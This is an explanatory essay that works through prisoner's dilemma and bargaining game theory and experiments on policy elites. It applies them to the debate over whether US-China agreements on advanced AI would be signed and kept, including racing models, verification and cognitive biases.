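# How Policy Elites Play Strategic Dilemmas, and What That Implies for Negotiations on AI

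## What the games predict and how elites are studied

A strategic dilemma is a situation in which each side's best choice depends on the other's, and individually sensible choices can leave all sides worse off. For example, two rival states may both arm for safety and end up poorer and no safer. Game theory, the mathematical study of such situations, gives exact answers about what players will do if they care only about their own payoffs. Scholars of international relations have long used those answers to explain why states fail to agree on arms, trade or the climate, and some observers now expect negotiations on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to fail for the same reason. Other researchers have had diplomats, legislators, officials and military officers play the standard games and answer questionnaires about invented situations. Comparing their choices with the theory requires stating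 exactly what it predicts, which is less than is often assumed.

### One round of the prisoner's dilemma

Defection means choosing one's own short-term gain over the cooperative option, as when a party breaks an agreement. Its standard model is the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), last revised in 2025, traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who studied it in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, where mathematicians worked on military strategy. Albert Tucker added the story of a prosecutor who offers each of two prisoners freedom for confessing against the other. With states in place of prisoners, cooperating might mean keeping to an arms limit and defecting might mean building weapons in secret. One common set of payoffs is 5, 3, 1 and 0, with A's payoff first in each cell:

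| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. A does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated.

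Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither player can gain by switching alone. If both cooperate, either player gains 2 by defecting. If only one cooperates, that player gains 1 by defecting. A promise to cooperate doesn't change these payoffs unless something enforces it, so the equilibrium stays the same.

The argument assumes that each player cares only about their own payoff. *Measuring Social Norms and Preferences Using Experimental Games* (2004), a guide for social scientists, uses "social preferences" for the way people rank different allocations of material payoffs. Such preferences can change the game even when the payoffs in the table stay the same. Suppose A values each point B receives at 0.7 of a point of A's own. Against a cooperator, A now counts 5.1 for cooperating (3 plus 0.7 times 3) and 5 for defecting. Against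 a defector, A counts 3.5 for cooperating and 1.7 for defecting. Cooperation is the better choice in both cases. "More cooperation than equilibrium theory predicts" therefore means more than it predicts *for players who care only about their own payoffs*, and someone who cooperates may be reasoning well about different goals.

### Ten rounds with a known end

Playing the game ten times does not help the same two players cooperate if both are self-interested, know the tenth round is the last, and reason backward from it. This holds even though each can reward or punish the other for earlier choices.

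In round ten there are no later rounds to consider, so the players face the one-round game and both defect. In round nine both know that each will get 1 in round ten no matter what they do now. That adds 1 to every payoff in the table, turning 5, 3, 1 and 0 into 6, 4, 2 and 1, and defecting still gives a higher payoff against either choice. In round eight the added amount is 2, and both defect again. By round one it is 9, the payoffs are 14, 12, 10 and 9, and both players still defect. Each gets 10 over the whole game, compared with 30 if both had cooperated throughout. This collapse of cooperation from a known last round is called unraveling, and the reasoning behind it is called backward induction.

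Game theorists state the result using subgame-perfect equilibrium, a stricter form of equilibrium developed by Reinhard Selten. It requires the players' strategies to be best replies to each other from every point the game could reach, including those it never reaches, so it rules out threats that a self-interested player would not carry out. In a prisoner's dilemma of fixed, known length, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is for both players to defect in every round.

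The proof is valid, but it needs strong assumptions. Each player must be certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. Each must also keep believing this after the other has cooperated for several rounds, even though the theory predicts that those rounds would never happen. Sensible players may well drop the belief. For that reason, *Backward-Induction Arguments* (2022), a philosophical defense of the argument for ideally rational and well-informed players, concedes that the argument has limited implications for ordinary, imperfect players.

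Even a small chance that the other player will reciprocate can make it worthwhile to cooperate for most of the game. Suppose A thinks B either always defects or plays tit for tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move. A considers cooperating in round one, copying B's previous move through round nine and defecting in round ten. Against tit for tat, this plan earns 32 points, compared with 14 for constant defection. Against a constant defector, it earns 9, compared with 10. The plan risks 1 point to gain 18, so it has the higher expected payoff if A thinks the probability that B plays tit for tat is more than 1 in 19. A 1982 paper by David Kreps and others, summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, showed formally that with some beliefs of this kind, there are equilibria in which both players defect only near the end.

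### No known last round

Many relationships have no fixed final round from which the backward argument could start. The prediction then depends on the discount factor δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. A payoff of 3 is worth 3δ today if it comes next round, 3δ² if it comes the round after, and so on.

Consider a strategy called grim trigger: cooperate until the other player defects, then defect forever. Nash described it in comments on a draft of Flood's report. If both play it, each receives 3 in every round, a stream worth 3/(1 − δ). A player who defects gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

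3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying through by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. Defecting gains 2 points now and loses 2 points in every later round, so it has no advantage once the discounted losses are at least as large as the gain. At δ = 0.8, cooperating is worth 15 and defecting 9. At δ = 0.3, cooperating is worth about 4.3 and defecting about 5.4.

The same number can also represent the chance that there will be a next round, without changing the algebra. A game that continues with probability 0.5 lasts two rounds on average, so cooperation can be an equilibrium even in a relationship that both sides expect to be short. If players also discount the future, the two numbers multiply. A weight of 0.9 and a continuation chance of 0.5 give 0.45, which is below the threshold.

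The 0.5 threshold depends on these payoffs and on using the harshest possible punishment. A player can always secure 1 per round by defecting, so no punishment is worse than permanent mutual defection, and below 0.5 no pair of strategies can keep both sides cooperating in every round. Milder punishments require more patient players. Against tit for tat, a player can alternate between getting 5 and 0 by defecting every other round, and deterring that requires a δ of at least 2/3. A bigger temptation also raises the threshold. If the sole defector got 9 instead of 5, grim trigger would need a δ of at least 0.75.

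Unraveling requires that the players can compute the particular round at which the future becomes too unlikely to matter, and that each believes the other has made the same computation. One could object that every real relationship ends eventually, so its length has some upper limit and unraveling should begin from there. The philosopher Gregory Kavka made an argument of this kind in 1983. But a vague awareness that the relationship will end someday doesn't let the players identify that round or give them reason to believe the other has done so.

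Game theory predicts defection for self-interested players in a single round, and in a series whose end they know, if they meet the demanding assumptions above. In an open-ended game with sufficiently patient players, steady cooperation is also an equilibrium. So is constant defection, because nobody gains by being the only cooperator. The folk theorem establishes that a great many patterns in between are equilibria as well. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, quote the theorists Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin, who called the theory of repeated games "somewhat disappointing" because it "does not make sharp predictions".

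### The public goods game and the ultimatum game

The public goods game extends the dilemma to larger groups. Each player can pay into a common pot, the experimenter multiplies the pot, and all players share it equally whether or not they paid. Suppose four players have $10 each and the pot doubles. If all pay in everything, each ends with $20. If nobody pays, each keeps $10. If three pay in everything and one pays nothing, the three end with $15 each and the fourth with $25. Each dollar a player pays in returns only 50 cents to that player, whatever the others do, so self-interested players would pay nothing. The dilemma exists whenever the multiplier is above 1, so the group gains from each contribution, but below the number of players, so the contributor loses. When the game is repeated for a known number of rounds, backward induction again predicts zero contributions in every round.

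In the ultimatum game, one player, the proposer, suggests how to split a fixed sum, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. The responder's demand is the smallest offer they say they will accept.

A Nash equilibrium in this game can include a large offer, although many accounts claim that "equilibrium" means an offer of almost nothing. Suppose the sum is $100, the proposer offers $40, and the responder will accept no less than $40. If the proposer offered less, the responder would refuse, and offering more would give money away. The responder would lose the deal by demanding more and gain nothing by demanding less. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, and the same reasoning works for $10, $50 or $90.

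Subgame perfection rules out nearly all of these equilibria. A self-interested responder who is offered $1 accepts, because $1 is better than nothing, so the threat to reject anything under $40 is not credible. The proposer foresees this and, if offers are in whole dollars, offers $1, or $0 if the responder accepts when indifferent.

In some experiments, the proposer does not move first. In *The role of self-interest in elite bargaining* (LeVeck, Hughes and colleagues, 2014), policy and business elites played a version in which the responder named a demand at the same time as the proposer named an offer. Because the responder does not see the offer before deciding, subgame perfection rules out none of the Nash equilibria. The prediction of a low offer still holds, because a demand of $1 does at least as well as any higher demand against every possible offer, and better against some.

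### Who counts as a policy elite

A policy elite is a person who makes, negotiates or directly advises on public policy, such as a diplomat, legislator, senior official or military officer. Political scientists differ on how broadly to define the term. In *How to Make Elite Experiments Work in International Relations*, Dietrich, Hardt and Swedlund (2021) use a narrow definition, limited to core decision makers who hold top positions, rank highest in their branch of authority and exercise significant influence over social and political change. Their examples range from ambassadors and senior judges to presidents. They accept advisers, diplomats and senior officers as proxies for presidents, who rarely take part in experiments.

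Some research on elites also includes people outside government. *Who's Elite and How the Answer Matters to Politics* (2019) separates state elites, meaning politicians and party officials, from interest elites, such as corporate and financial leaders, who try to influence them. This distinction matters for interpreting LeVeck and colleagues' sample of 102 elites, of whom 67 had high-level government experience, 27 were senior strategists in firms, and 8 came from think tanks and nongovernmental organizations. The corporate strategists may know a great deal about bargaining without ever having spoken for a state.

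Hafner-Burton, in *Elite Decisionmaking and International Law*, describes a study of more than 100 American elites. Recruiting them took almost two years and relied on personal contacts who then introduced their peers, so the group was not a random sample of any government. Hardt and Swedlund (2021), in *Elite Experiments*, recall that many scholars long considered studies of elites too risky, costly or difficult, and used students or members of the public instead. These participants had to imagine being a foreign-policy adviser, often for the first time.

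### Three kinds of evidence

Experiments on elites come in three kinds, and "more than equilibrium theory predicts" has a different meaning in each.

Games come closest to the theory because the experimenter sets the rules and payoffs. LeVeck and colleagues had elites bargain anonymously with other elites over a $100 lottery prize. Other games use hypothetical stakes, partly because, as Hafner-Burton notes, many elites cannot accept the payments that researchers usually offer. Any cooperation in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, or in one with a known end, exceeds the theory's prediction, as does any contribution to a public good. In an open-ended game with a discount factor above the threshold, even full cooperation does not exceed the prediction, because it is an equilibrium.

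The ultimatum game is harder to interpret because an offer of $40 exceeds the subgame-perfect prediction but fits a Nash equilibrium. Generous offers and high demands also both depart from the self-interested baseline, but a generous offer makes a deal more likely and a high demand makes it less likely. An elite who demands more than theory predicts is therefore not being more cooperative.

Researchers also use games to measure traits. In a guessing game called the beauty contest, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to, say, two-thirds of the average. A player who expects the others to pick at random, averaging 50, picks about 33. One who expects everyone else to reason that far picks about 22. Repeating this reasoning without limit leads to 0, the Nash equilibrium, so a higher number indicates fewer steps of reasoning, not generosity. To measure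 patience, researchers offered twenty choices between $100 in thirty days and a larger sum in sixty. The number of times a person chooses the larger sum is a rough guide to their own discount factor for money, and a much looser guide to the weight they would give to the future of a treaty while acting for a government.

Survey experiments give respondents randomly assigned versions of a scenario and compare the answers. Hafner-Burton and her coauthors asked elites whether they would support ratifying a trade agreement that either included or lacked a formal mechanism for settling disputes. Random assignment lets a researcher attribute a difference in answers to the mechanism. But the scenario has no payoff table, and respondents fill in the costs and benefits for themselves, so equilibrium theory yields a benchmark only if the researcher adds a model. In this scenario a country gained most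 if the others also joined and complied. With such payoffs, joining can be the best reply to others who join, in which case broad support for ratification would not exceed the equilibrium prediction.

Tests of judgment involve no opponent, so the benchmark is accuracy rather than an equilibrium. A researcher might ask officials factual questions or request forecasts, have them state how sure they are, and check the answers. Statements made with 80 percent confidence should prove true about 80 percent of the time, and officials are overconfident to the extent that fewer do. *The Cognitive Revolution and the Political Psychology of Elite Decision Making* (Hafner-Burton, Hughes and Victor 2013) accordingly treats skill in strategic bargaining and overconfidence as separate attributes that the same person can have. Judgment still affects play, because players apply the discount-factor threshold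 to their own estimate of whether the game will continue. If a relationship has a 0.6 chance of continuing each round and an official is wrongly sure it is only 0.4, that official will defect where cooperation could have lasted.

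## The prediction that AI negotiations will end in defection

Most people who expect AI negotiations to fail are thinking of the United States and China, and of AI that could outperform humans at nearly every intellectual task. Writers call such AI artificial general intelligence (AGI) when it roughly matches people and superintelligence when it far surpasses them. Those who expect failure believe the first state to build it would gain so much that no state could trust a rival's promise to wait.

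### Who makes the prediction

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that the hope for a safety treaty "seems fanciful" because breakout is too easy, meaning that a party could violate the deal and race ahead by using AI systems to build better ones. He added that climate treaties, which he considered a much easier problem, have not gone well either.

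*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), written by an AI safety researcher, a former head of Google and the founder of the data company Scale AI, is as dismissive of a voluntary pause: "Without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged." *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) goes further, arguing that China favors AI arms control partly because "Beijing intends to cheat", knowing that the law will hold American firms to rules that party officials in China will ignore.

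Other writers stop short of predicting defection. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two "barely controlled" races, one between companies and one between superpowers, and sees "little sign" of an arms control agreement. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from Perry World House and RAND, argues that traditional arms control is ill-suited to AGI but proposes other models, including an "AI cartel".

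Alex Karp, the head of the software company Palantir, has stated a premise of the prediction, though not the prediction itself. *Palantir CEO Says a Surveillance State Is Preferable to China Winning* (Gizmodo) quotes him as saying that either America or China will be "the dominant player" and that the rules will be very different depending on which. In September 2026 he warned that being left behind may endanger countries more than the technology's own harms (IANS, *Being left behind in AI poses biggest risk to countries*, 2026). The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, drew the practical conclusion and suggested a Manhattan Project to build AI systems. Hendrycks and his coauthors oppose that project because they expect China to respond with sabotage or worse.

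### A lead worth the risk

The argument starts with the size of the military advantage that AI could give. Aschenbrenner compares it to the coalition's advantage in the 1991 Gulf War, when a technological lead of 20 to 30 years let the coalition kill between 20,000 and 50,000 Iraqi soldiers while losing 292 people. He thinks superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years, or possibly months, might be as decisive. If he is right, the loser in the prisoner's dilemma comes close to losing its sovereignty, and the temptation to defect is very strong.

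*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives an early formal version of this prediction. In its model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity.

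Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Cutting safety by a tiny amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. The same cut adds a disaster risk of ε in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives

*s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

When μ = 1, dropping every precaution makes up for the largest possible gap in capability. If enmity is also at its maximum, *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, it is 80 percent. Halving the enmity between two teams brings the risk to zero. Letting two fully hostile teams see each other's capabilities raises the risk from 50 to 67 percent, which is a problem for any agreement that relies on openness. But the model doesn't include a treaty. Armstrong and colleagues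 suggest that agreements could move the teams away from this equilibrium, so their result shows why states would want a treaty but doesn't show that one would collapse.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that once a race is under way, fear of a disaster that spares nobody won't restrain the two sides. A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose deploying AGI has an 80 percent chance of winning a prize worth 100 and a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe in which each side loses 1,000. If the rival is about to deploy, waiting has an expected value of −200, because the prize is gone and the catastrophe may still happen. Deploying first has an expected value of 80 − 200 = −120, which is better by 80. If each side would lose 10,000 in a catastrophe, the two values are −2,000 and −1,920, and deploying first is still better by 80, because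 the expected loss from catastrophe is the same for both choices.

The expected cost of catastrophe cancels out only because the rival is going to deploy. If the rival would hold back, waiting is worth 0 and deploying is worth −120, so even a purely self-interested state does better to hold back. If a catastrophe costs 300, deploying against a restrained rival is worth 80 − 60 = 20, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. Each side deploys whatever the other does, and if they race with equal chances, each expects −20 instead of the 0 that mutual restraint would have given. Lisa Abraham and two coauthors reached the corresponding general result in 2025, which Tan summarizes as saying that mutual restraint becomes a stable equilibrium when the cost of the risk exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan answers that Abraham and her coauthors model the choice before the race begins, while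 in his game the opponent's acceleration is the default.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about what each government believes. In the two-state model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), pausing also serves a state's own interest once costs pass certain thresholds. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone, make the point without a model in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book. They grant that a government might gamble if it saw a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. Leaders who saw the project as suicide would have much less reason to break a treaty. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum instead dispute the value of winning. They argue that losing the race is far less frightening if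 AI doesn't give the winner a decisive strategic advantage, and that a state has no urgent need to race if its rival isn't racing.

### Why a signed treaty would not hold

Aschenbrenner worries that even if two governments signed an AI treaty, one of them would secretly start a crash program. He contrasts AI with the nuclear agreements of the 1980s, which left each superpower with thousands of warheads. A few hundred extra warheads would not have stopped the other side from retaliating, so cheating could not have overturned that balance. But when each side has very few weapons, or the technology is changing fast, a cheater can overtake everyone before they respond. He puts both AI and the naval limits of the 1920s in this category.

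Even people who expect treaties to fail disagree about how well a state could hide such a program. Dodge and Hochberg say that proprietary models make effective verification "impossible". Hendrycks and his coauthors call an unverified treaty "toothless", because each side would fear the other's secret work and continue its own. But they also write that satellites can easily find undeclared data centers, and their strategy depends on states being able to watch each other's projects. It is harder to tell what a visible data center is doing, so they suggest inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site complies.

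Detecting a violation does not stop it, however. In Hendrycks and his coauthors' account, there is "no central authority" above states, so the parties have to punish violations themselves. In Dodge and Hochberg's main historical case, the other parties to the Treaty of Versailles knew that Germany was violating its arms limits but lacked the political will to act. Hendrycks and his coauthors object to treaties that have no force behind them, and they would deter violations with the threat of sabotage, ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and expect it to give states a reason to accept verification later.

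Finally, a decisive AI system would work like the last round of a repeated game, because the side that had it would no longer need to fear retaliation. Nobody knows when that round will come, so the strict backward induction of the ten-round game does not apply. But the argument does not need a known end date, because a breach of the agreement may itself end the game.

The open-ended prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 shows how much this matters. Without a decisive system, the threat of permanent punishment sustains cooperation when the discount factor δ is at least 0.5. Now suppose that a breach has a probability *q* of producing a lead so large that the other side can never retaliate. The defector then gets 5 in every later round instead of 1. Cooperation is at least as good as defecting when

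3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ(1 + 4*q*)/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/(2(1 − *q*)). If *q* is 0.25, δ must be at least two-thirds. If *q* is 0.5, δ would have to be 1, and no government that discounts the future at all would keep the treaty. A risk that the breach causes a catastrophe would reduce its value and lower the threshold again.

When a decisive system is far off, *q* is close to zero and a treaty can hold, but *q* rises as developers get closer. Tan similarly concludes that verifying AGI research slows the race during development but brings instability at the "breakout" stage, which he would reduce by making the winner share the prize. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of controls built into AI chips, argues that agreements that only verify become unstable if even a short violation could bring a decisive advantage before others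 respond, and that agreements enforced by the chips themselves then look safer.

Cooperation could then unravel backward. If each side expects the other to break out once *q* is high enough, each gains by moving slightly earlier, and each can foresee that too. Their estimates of when *q* gets that high may well differ by years, so the strict proof fails, but that would hardly reassure a government that thinks its rival's estimate is earlier than its own.

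### Why leaders might fit the theory better than students

Defenders of this prediction can argue that although laboratory volunteers often cooperate, this doesn't show how heads of government will behave. Before testing this view, LeVeck and colleagues write that much of the literature assumes elites are more rational than other people and show fewer biases. Studies of professional tennis players, soccer players and traders gave this assumption some support, since learning and attrition seemed to bring people in those jobs closer to self-interested, profit-maximizing play. The prevailing view of diplomacy was that elites "merely pay lip service to issues like equity".

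The reasoning is easy to extend to AI talks. People who bargain badly tend to lose their posts, and those who remain have had decades of practice. They also have staff to work out the payoffs and the rival's options, so a leader can act on good game theory without being a good game theorist. Negotiators are also answerable for their country's gains. A student who gives half of $10 to a stranger is being generous with her own money, whereas a negotiator who trusts a rival on AI is risking other people's security. According to LeVeck and colleagues, standard models of international bargaining assume that governments are self-interested and that policy elites reliably represent them.

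I would not give much weight to the studies of athletes and traders. LeVeck and colleagues note that those studies used competitive games with a single equilibrium, or markets where experience plausibly pushes people toward a particular price. Bargaining games often have many equilibria, and at least two models show that learning can move players away from the subgame-perfect one. The argument also has a gap, because skill and self-interest lead to defection only in games where defection is the best choice. In an open-ended game with a low enough *q*, a shrewd and patient leader who cares only about national gain has good reason to keep the treaty. A leader who expects a catastrophe if either side deploys also has good reason to want a treaty.

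### No agreement, or a broken one

"Negotiations will fail" can mean that the United States and China will never sign an agreement that limits advanced AI, or that they will sign one and then break it. Governments that expect cheating have less reason to sign, but the two claims need different evidence, and a writer can hold one without the other. Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty between close competitors is very unlikely to work, yet he expects the United States to offer China a deal once an American victory is certain, with noninterference and a share of the benefits in return for safety rules. Dodge and Hochberg expect China to join any framework that gives it an advantage, so they would see its signature as weak evidence that it will comply.

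A binding limit on frontier development, signed while the two countries were still close competitors, would count against the claim that nobody will sign. A joint statement or a channel for talks would not, since neither requires a party to give up anything it could gain by racing. The absence of a treaty is weaker evidence for defection than it looks. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They concede that the political will for it does not yet exist, but they believe it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. Talks can also fail without any defection if one side rejects its share of the gains, as a responder can in the ultimatum game.

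The claim that a signed agreement will be broken is harder to test, because testing it requires a treaty. Years of compliance would count against it only if a party had the chips and skill to break out and some chance of escaping detection, but still complied, because the theory already predicts compliance when cheating would gain nothing. A small violation followed by a penalty and a return to the rules would also be evidence against the claim, which predicts that the first serious breach restarts the race.

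Dodge and Hochberg predict that China will cheat and the United States will comply, whereas the symmetric game predicts that both will cheat. A secret American program would therefore contradict their prediction but be consistent with the game.

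## Three answers from behavioral research

Behavioral researchers study how people actually choose, rather than how a perfectly rational and self-interested player would. The debate over their work has produced three replies to the prediction that AI negotiations will end in defection. The first is that officials care about fairness and promises, so an agreement they regard as fair can last. The second is that conflict is likely, but more because of errors of judgment than self-interest. The third is that experiments on individuals reveal little about states.

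### Fair agreements can hold

In LeVeck and colleagues' bargaining game, experienced officials and executives held out for larger shares than students did. The researchers conclude that countries will be more likely to adopt agreements on trade or the climate if all of them see the terms as fair. A government may reject a deal that would benefit it if it thinks another government would gain too much.

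LeVeck and colleagues use this idea to explain the long deadlock over climate change. The cheapest way to cut emissions would be for every nation to adopt the same carbon price. Diplomats reject this because it would burden developing countries that have done less to cause the warming. They cite instead the "common but differentiated responsibilities" in the preamble to the United Nations climate convention. Analysts often dismiss the phrase as cheap talk, but LeVeck and colleagues consider it the organizing principle of climate diplomacy. Since the 2009 Copenhagen conference, diplomats have also set up institutions that transfer money to poorer countries, although the donors gain no tangible economic benefit.

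If unfair terms caused the deadlock, negotiators can address it by changing the terms. Coauthor David Victor drew that hopeful conclusion in *Seasoned policymakers drive the fairest bargain of all* (2014), a University of California, San Diego press release: "It might just be easier to solve the world's problems than many experts think." But concern for fairness can also prevent agreement. According to LeVeck and colleagues, even the most inequitable climate accord would probably have left nearly all nations better off than the status quo.

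People can also mean different things by fairness. In *What's Fair in International Politics?*, Powers, Kertzer and colleagues (2022) surveyed Americans and distinguished equality from equity. Equality usually means that everyone gets the same, while equity means that each side's share reflects what it has put in. When two strangers divide $100, neither has put in anything, so a $50 share for each is both equal and equitable. The United States and China could easily disagree about limits on computing power. The same cap for both would be equal, but the country that had invested more in data centers might think it deserved a higher one.

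Defenders of this view also answer the claim that experience makes bargainers more selfish. LeVeck and colleagues cite evolutionary models in which inexperienced proposers don't know how little others will accept, so they offer close to half. Those offers reward responders who hold out for a large share, and other players copy those responders. Selection could also make such responders more common if people who settle for too little lose their jobs.

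Even a fair treaty may be broken when keeping it becomes inconvenient. *No False Promises* (Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor, 2017) suggests that policy elites consider this risk before joining. In its survey experiment about a trade agreement, 95 American policy elites were less willing to join if there was a 50 percent chance that their own country would later default, whether or not the agreement had a formal enforcement mechanism. The more patient ones were especially reluctant, perhaps because they gave more weight to the long-term effects of a broken promise. These results count against the view, held by some scholars, that leaders readily sign treaties their countries may not keep because breaking them has few consequences. Some cases do fit that view. Russia has joined 11 of 18 global human rights treaties and overtly violates them, and the United States signed the Kyoto Protocol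 on climate change in 1997 without a politically viable way to make the cuts it required.

If officials elsewhere feel the same way, a government's signature is some evidence that it means to comply, contrary to what Dodge and Hochberg say about China. The survey can't settle that dispute, because it covered only Americans and because worrying that a later government will default is different from planning to cheat from the start.

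Officials who care about fairness don't cooperate with everyone. *Fair is Fair* (Kertzer and Rathbun 2015) combines a laboratory bargaining experiment with archival research on British, French and German diplomacy between the world wars. It distinguishes "prosocials", who care about the other side's outcome as well as their own, from "proselfs", who care mainly about their own. Prosocials exploit their bargaining leverage less, which helps explain why some pairs of negotiators avoid failure. But when a partner is consistently selfish, prosocials behave like proselfs. An AI agreement between two fair-minded governments could therefore last, but a fair-minded government would stop being generous toward a consistently selfish one.

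### Errors of judgment favor hawks

In *Hawkish Biases* (2009), psychologist Daniel Kahneman and Jonathan Renshon, who studies national security decisions, imagine a leader who hears conflicting advice from a hawk and a dove. They list seven biases, or predictable errors in judgment and choice, and argue that almost all of them make the hawk more persuasive than he deserves to be.

Some of these biases distort a leader's view of the rival. People tend to explain what others do by their character and neglect their circumstances, which psychologists call the fundamental attribution error. In an early experiment, participants read essays for or against Fidel Castro and inferred that the writers believed what they had written, even when they knew the writers had been assigned a side. When people already distrust a rival, they blame hostile acts on the rival's nature and assume that circumstances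 forced any friendly ones.

People also overestimate how obvious their own intentions are. Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state during the Korean War, wrote that the Chinese could have had no evidence of a threat from the United Nations forces advancing toward the Yalu River. China saw the advance as a threat and sent almost 800,000 troops.

This kind of mistake could start an AI race that neither side wants. In the invented example where a catastrophe is worth −1,000 to each side, deploying is worth −120, and waiting is worth 0 if the rival waits and −200 if it deploys. A government should therefore wait if it thinks its rival is less than 60 percent likely to deploy. If the evidence supports 50 percent but suspicion raises the government's estimate to 70, it will deploy, and its rival's fears will prove justified.

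Other biases make a settlement harder to reach even when both sides want one. In one experiment, people who had just received a coffee mug valued it at $7.12, while people choosing between a mug and cash valued it at $3.50. Kahneman and Renshon attribute this gap to loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. Suppose two countries consider scrapping 10 percent of their arsenals, and each weighs losses twice as heavily as gains. Each values the rival's cut at 10 and its own at −20, so an even trade looks like a loss of 10. Each would want the rival to cut more than twice as much as it does, which can't happen for both. Leaders also dread the regret of trusting an opponent who then betrays them, which is the outcome worth 0 in the prisoner's dilemma.

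People also judge a proposal by who they think made it. Israeli Jews rated a real Israeli peace plan less favorably when researchers attributed it to the Palestinians. Kahneman and Renshon would probably expect Dodge and Hochberg's suspicion of China to persuade more Americans than the evidence warrants. But the suspicion could still be justified. Kahneman and Renshon agree that leaders have a duty to be wary, and wish that more politicians in the 1930s had blamed Hitler's actions on his character instead of excusing them as a reaction to the Treaty of Versailles.

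A less familiar bias, which Kahneman and Renshon call pseudo-certainty, affects decisions made in stages. In one problem, players have a 25 percent chance of reaching a second stage, and must choose in advance between a sure $30 there and an 80 percent chance of $45. Seventy-four percent choose the sure $30. Without the stages, the same choice is between a 25 percent chance of $30 and a 20 percent chance of $45, and 58 percent then prefer the $45. The $30 is certain only for players who reach the second stage, which most do not.

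They see the same mistake in Israel's debate in the 1970s over returning the Sinai Peninsula to Egypt. Hawks argued that the territory would be a great advantage in a war, but neglected the chance that returning it would prevent one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that keeping the Sinai meant a 50 percent chance of war and a 20 percent chance of losing it, while returning it meant a 10 percent chance of war and a 40 percent chance of losing it. Returning the Sinai would cut the overall chance of losing a war from 10 percent to 4 percent. A leader who looked only at the second stage, the war itself, would see the chance of losing double from 20 to 40 percent, and refuse. Israel agreed to return the Sinai in 1978, and decades of peace with Egypt followed. Someone who argues that a lead in AI would be indispensable if a treaty collapsed makes the hawks' mistake if he ignores how much the treaty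 lowers the chance of a race.

Finally, leaders may be too sure of winning. In *Overconfidence and War*, Johnson (2004) examines two crises that led to war, the First World War and Vietnam, and two that did not, Munich and the Cuban missile crisis. He argues that in the wars, leaders overestimated themselves and underestimated their adversaries. Kahneman and Renshon add that wars generally occur when the rivals' estimates of their own chances of winning sum to more than 100 percent.

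The same could happen in an AI race. If a catastrophe costs each side 300, racing with equal chances of winning is worth −20 to each, while mutual restraint is worth 0. But a government that thinks it has more than a 75 percent chance of winning expects to gain from the race. Both governments can believe this, although at most one can be right.

Officials may not share all of these biases. Kahneman and Renshon note that experienced traders show little loss aversion, and that people readily give up things they hold only as bargaining chips. Hafner-Burton writes that experienced elites are often less averse to losses than other people but prone to overconfidence. Competition for power might not remove that overconfidence. *Fortune Favours the Bold* (Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman, 2011) uses a computer simulation to argue that overconfidence can bring advantages in war. Johnson's *Strategic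 Instincts* (2020) argues that biases can sometimes guide good decisions in international politics. A leader who overrates his position may get better terms by holding out longer, even if overconfidence makes fighting more common.

### Individuals in a game are not states

Kahneman and Renshon took their evidence from experiments that did not involve conflict. They call it "simply unreasonable" to expect a theory of choices between gambles to explain how leaders wage war and negotiate peace. Skeptics can raise the same objection to games in which officials seem to care about fairness. The economists Steven Levitt and John List discussed the general problem in a 2007 article on what laboratory measures of social preferences reveal about the real world.

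The size of the stakes is an obvious difference. Suppose a responder would give up at most $30 to avoid accepting an unfair split. She rejects $20 out of $100 but accepts $200,000 out of $1 million, although the split is the same. A fixed limit like this would hardly affect a decision about a country's security, but a limit that grows with the stakes could matter a great deal.

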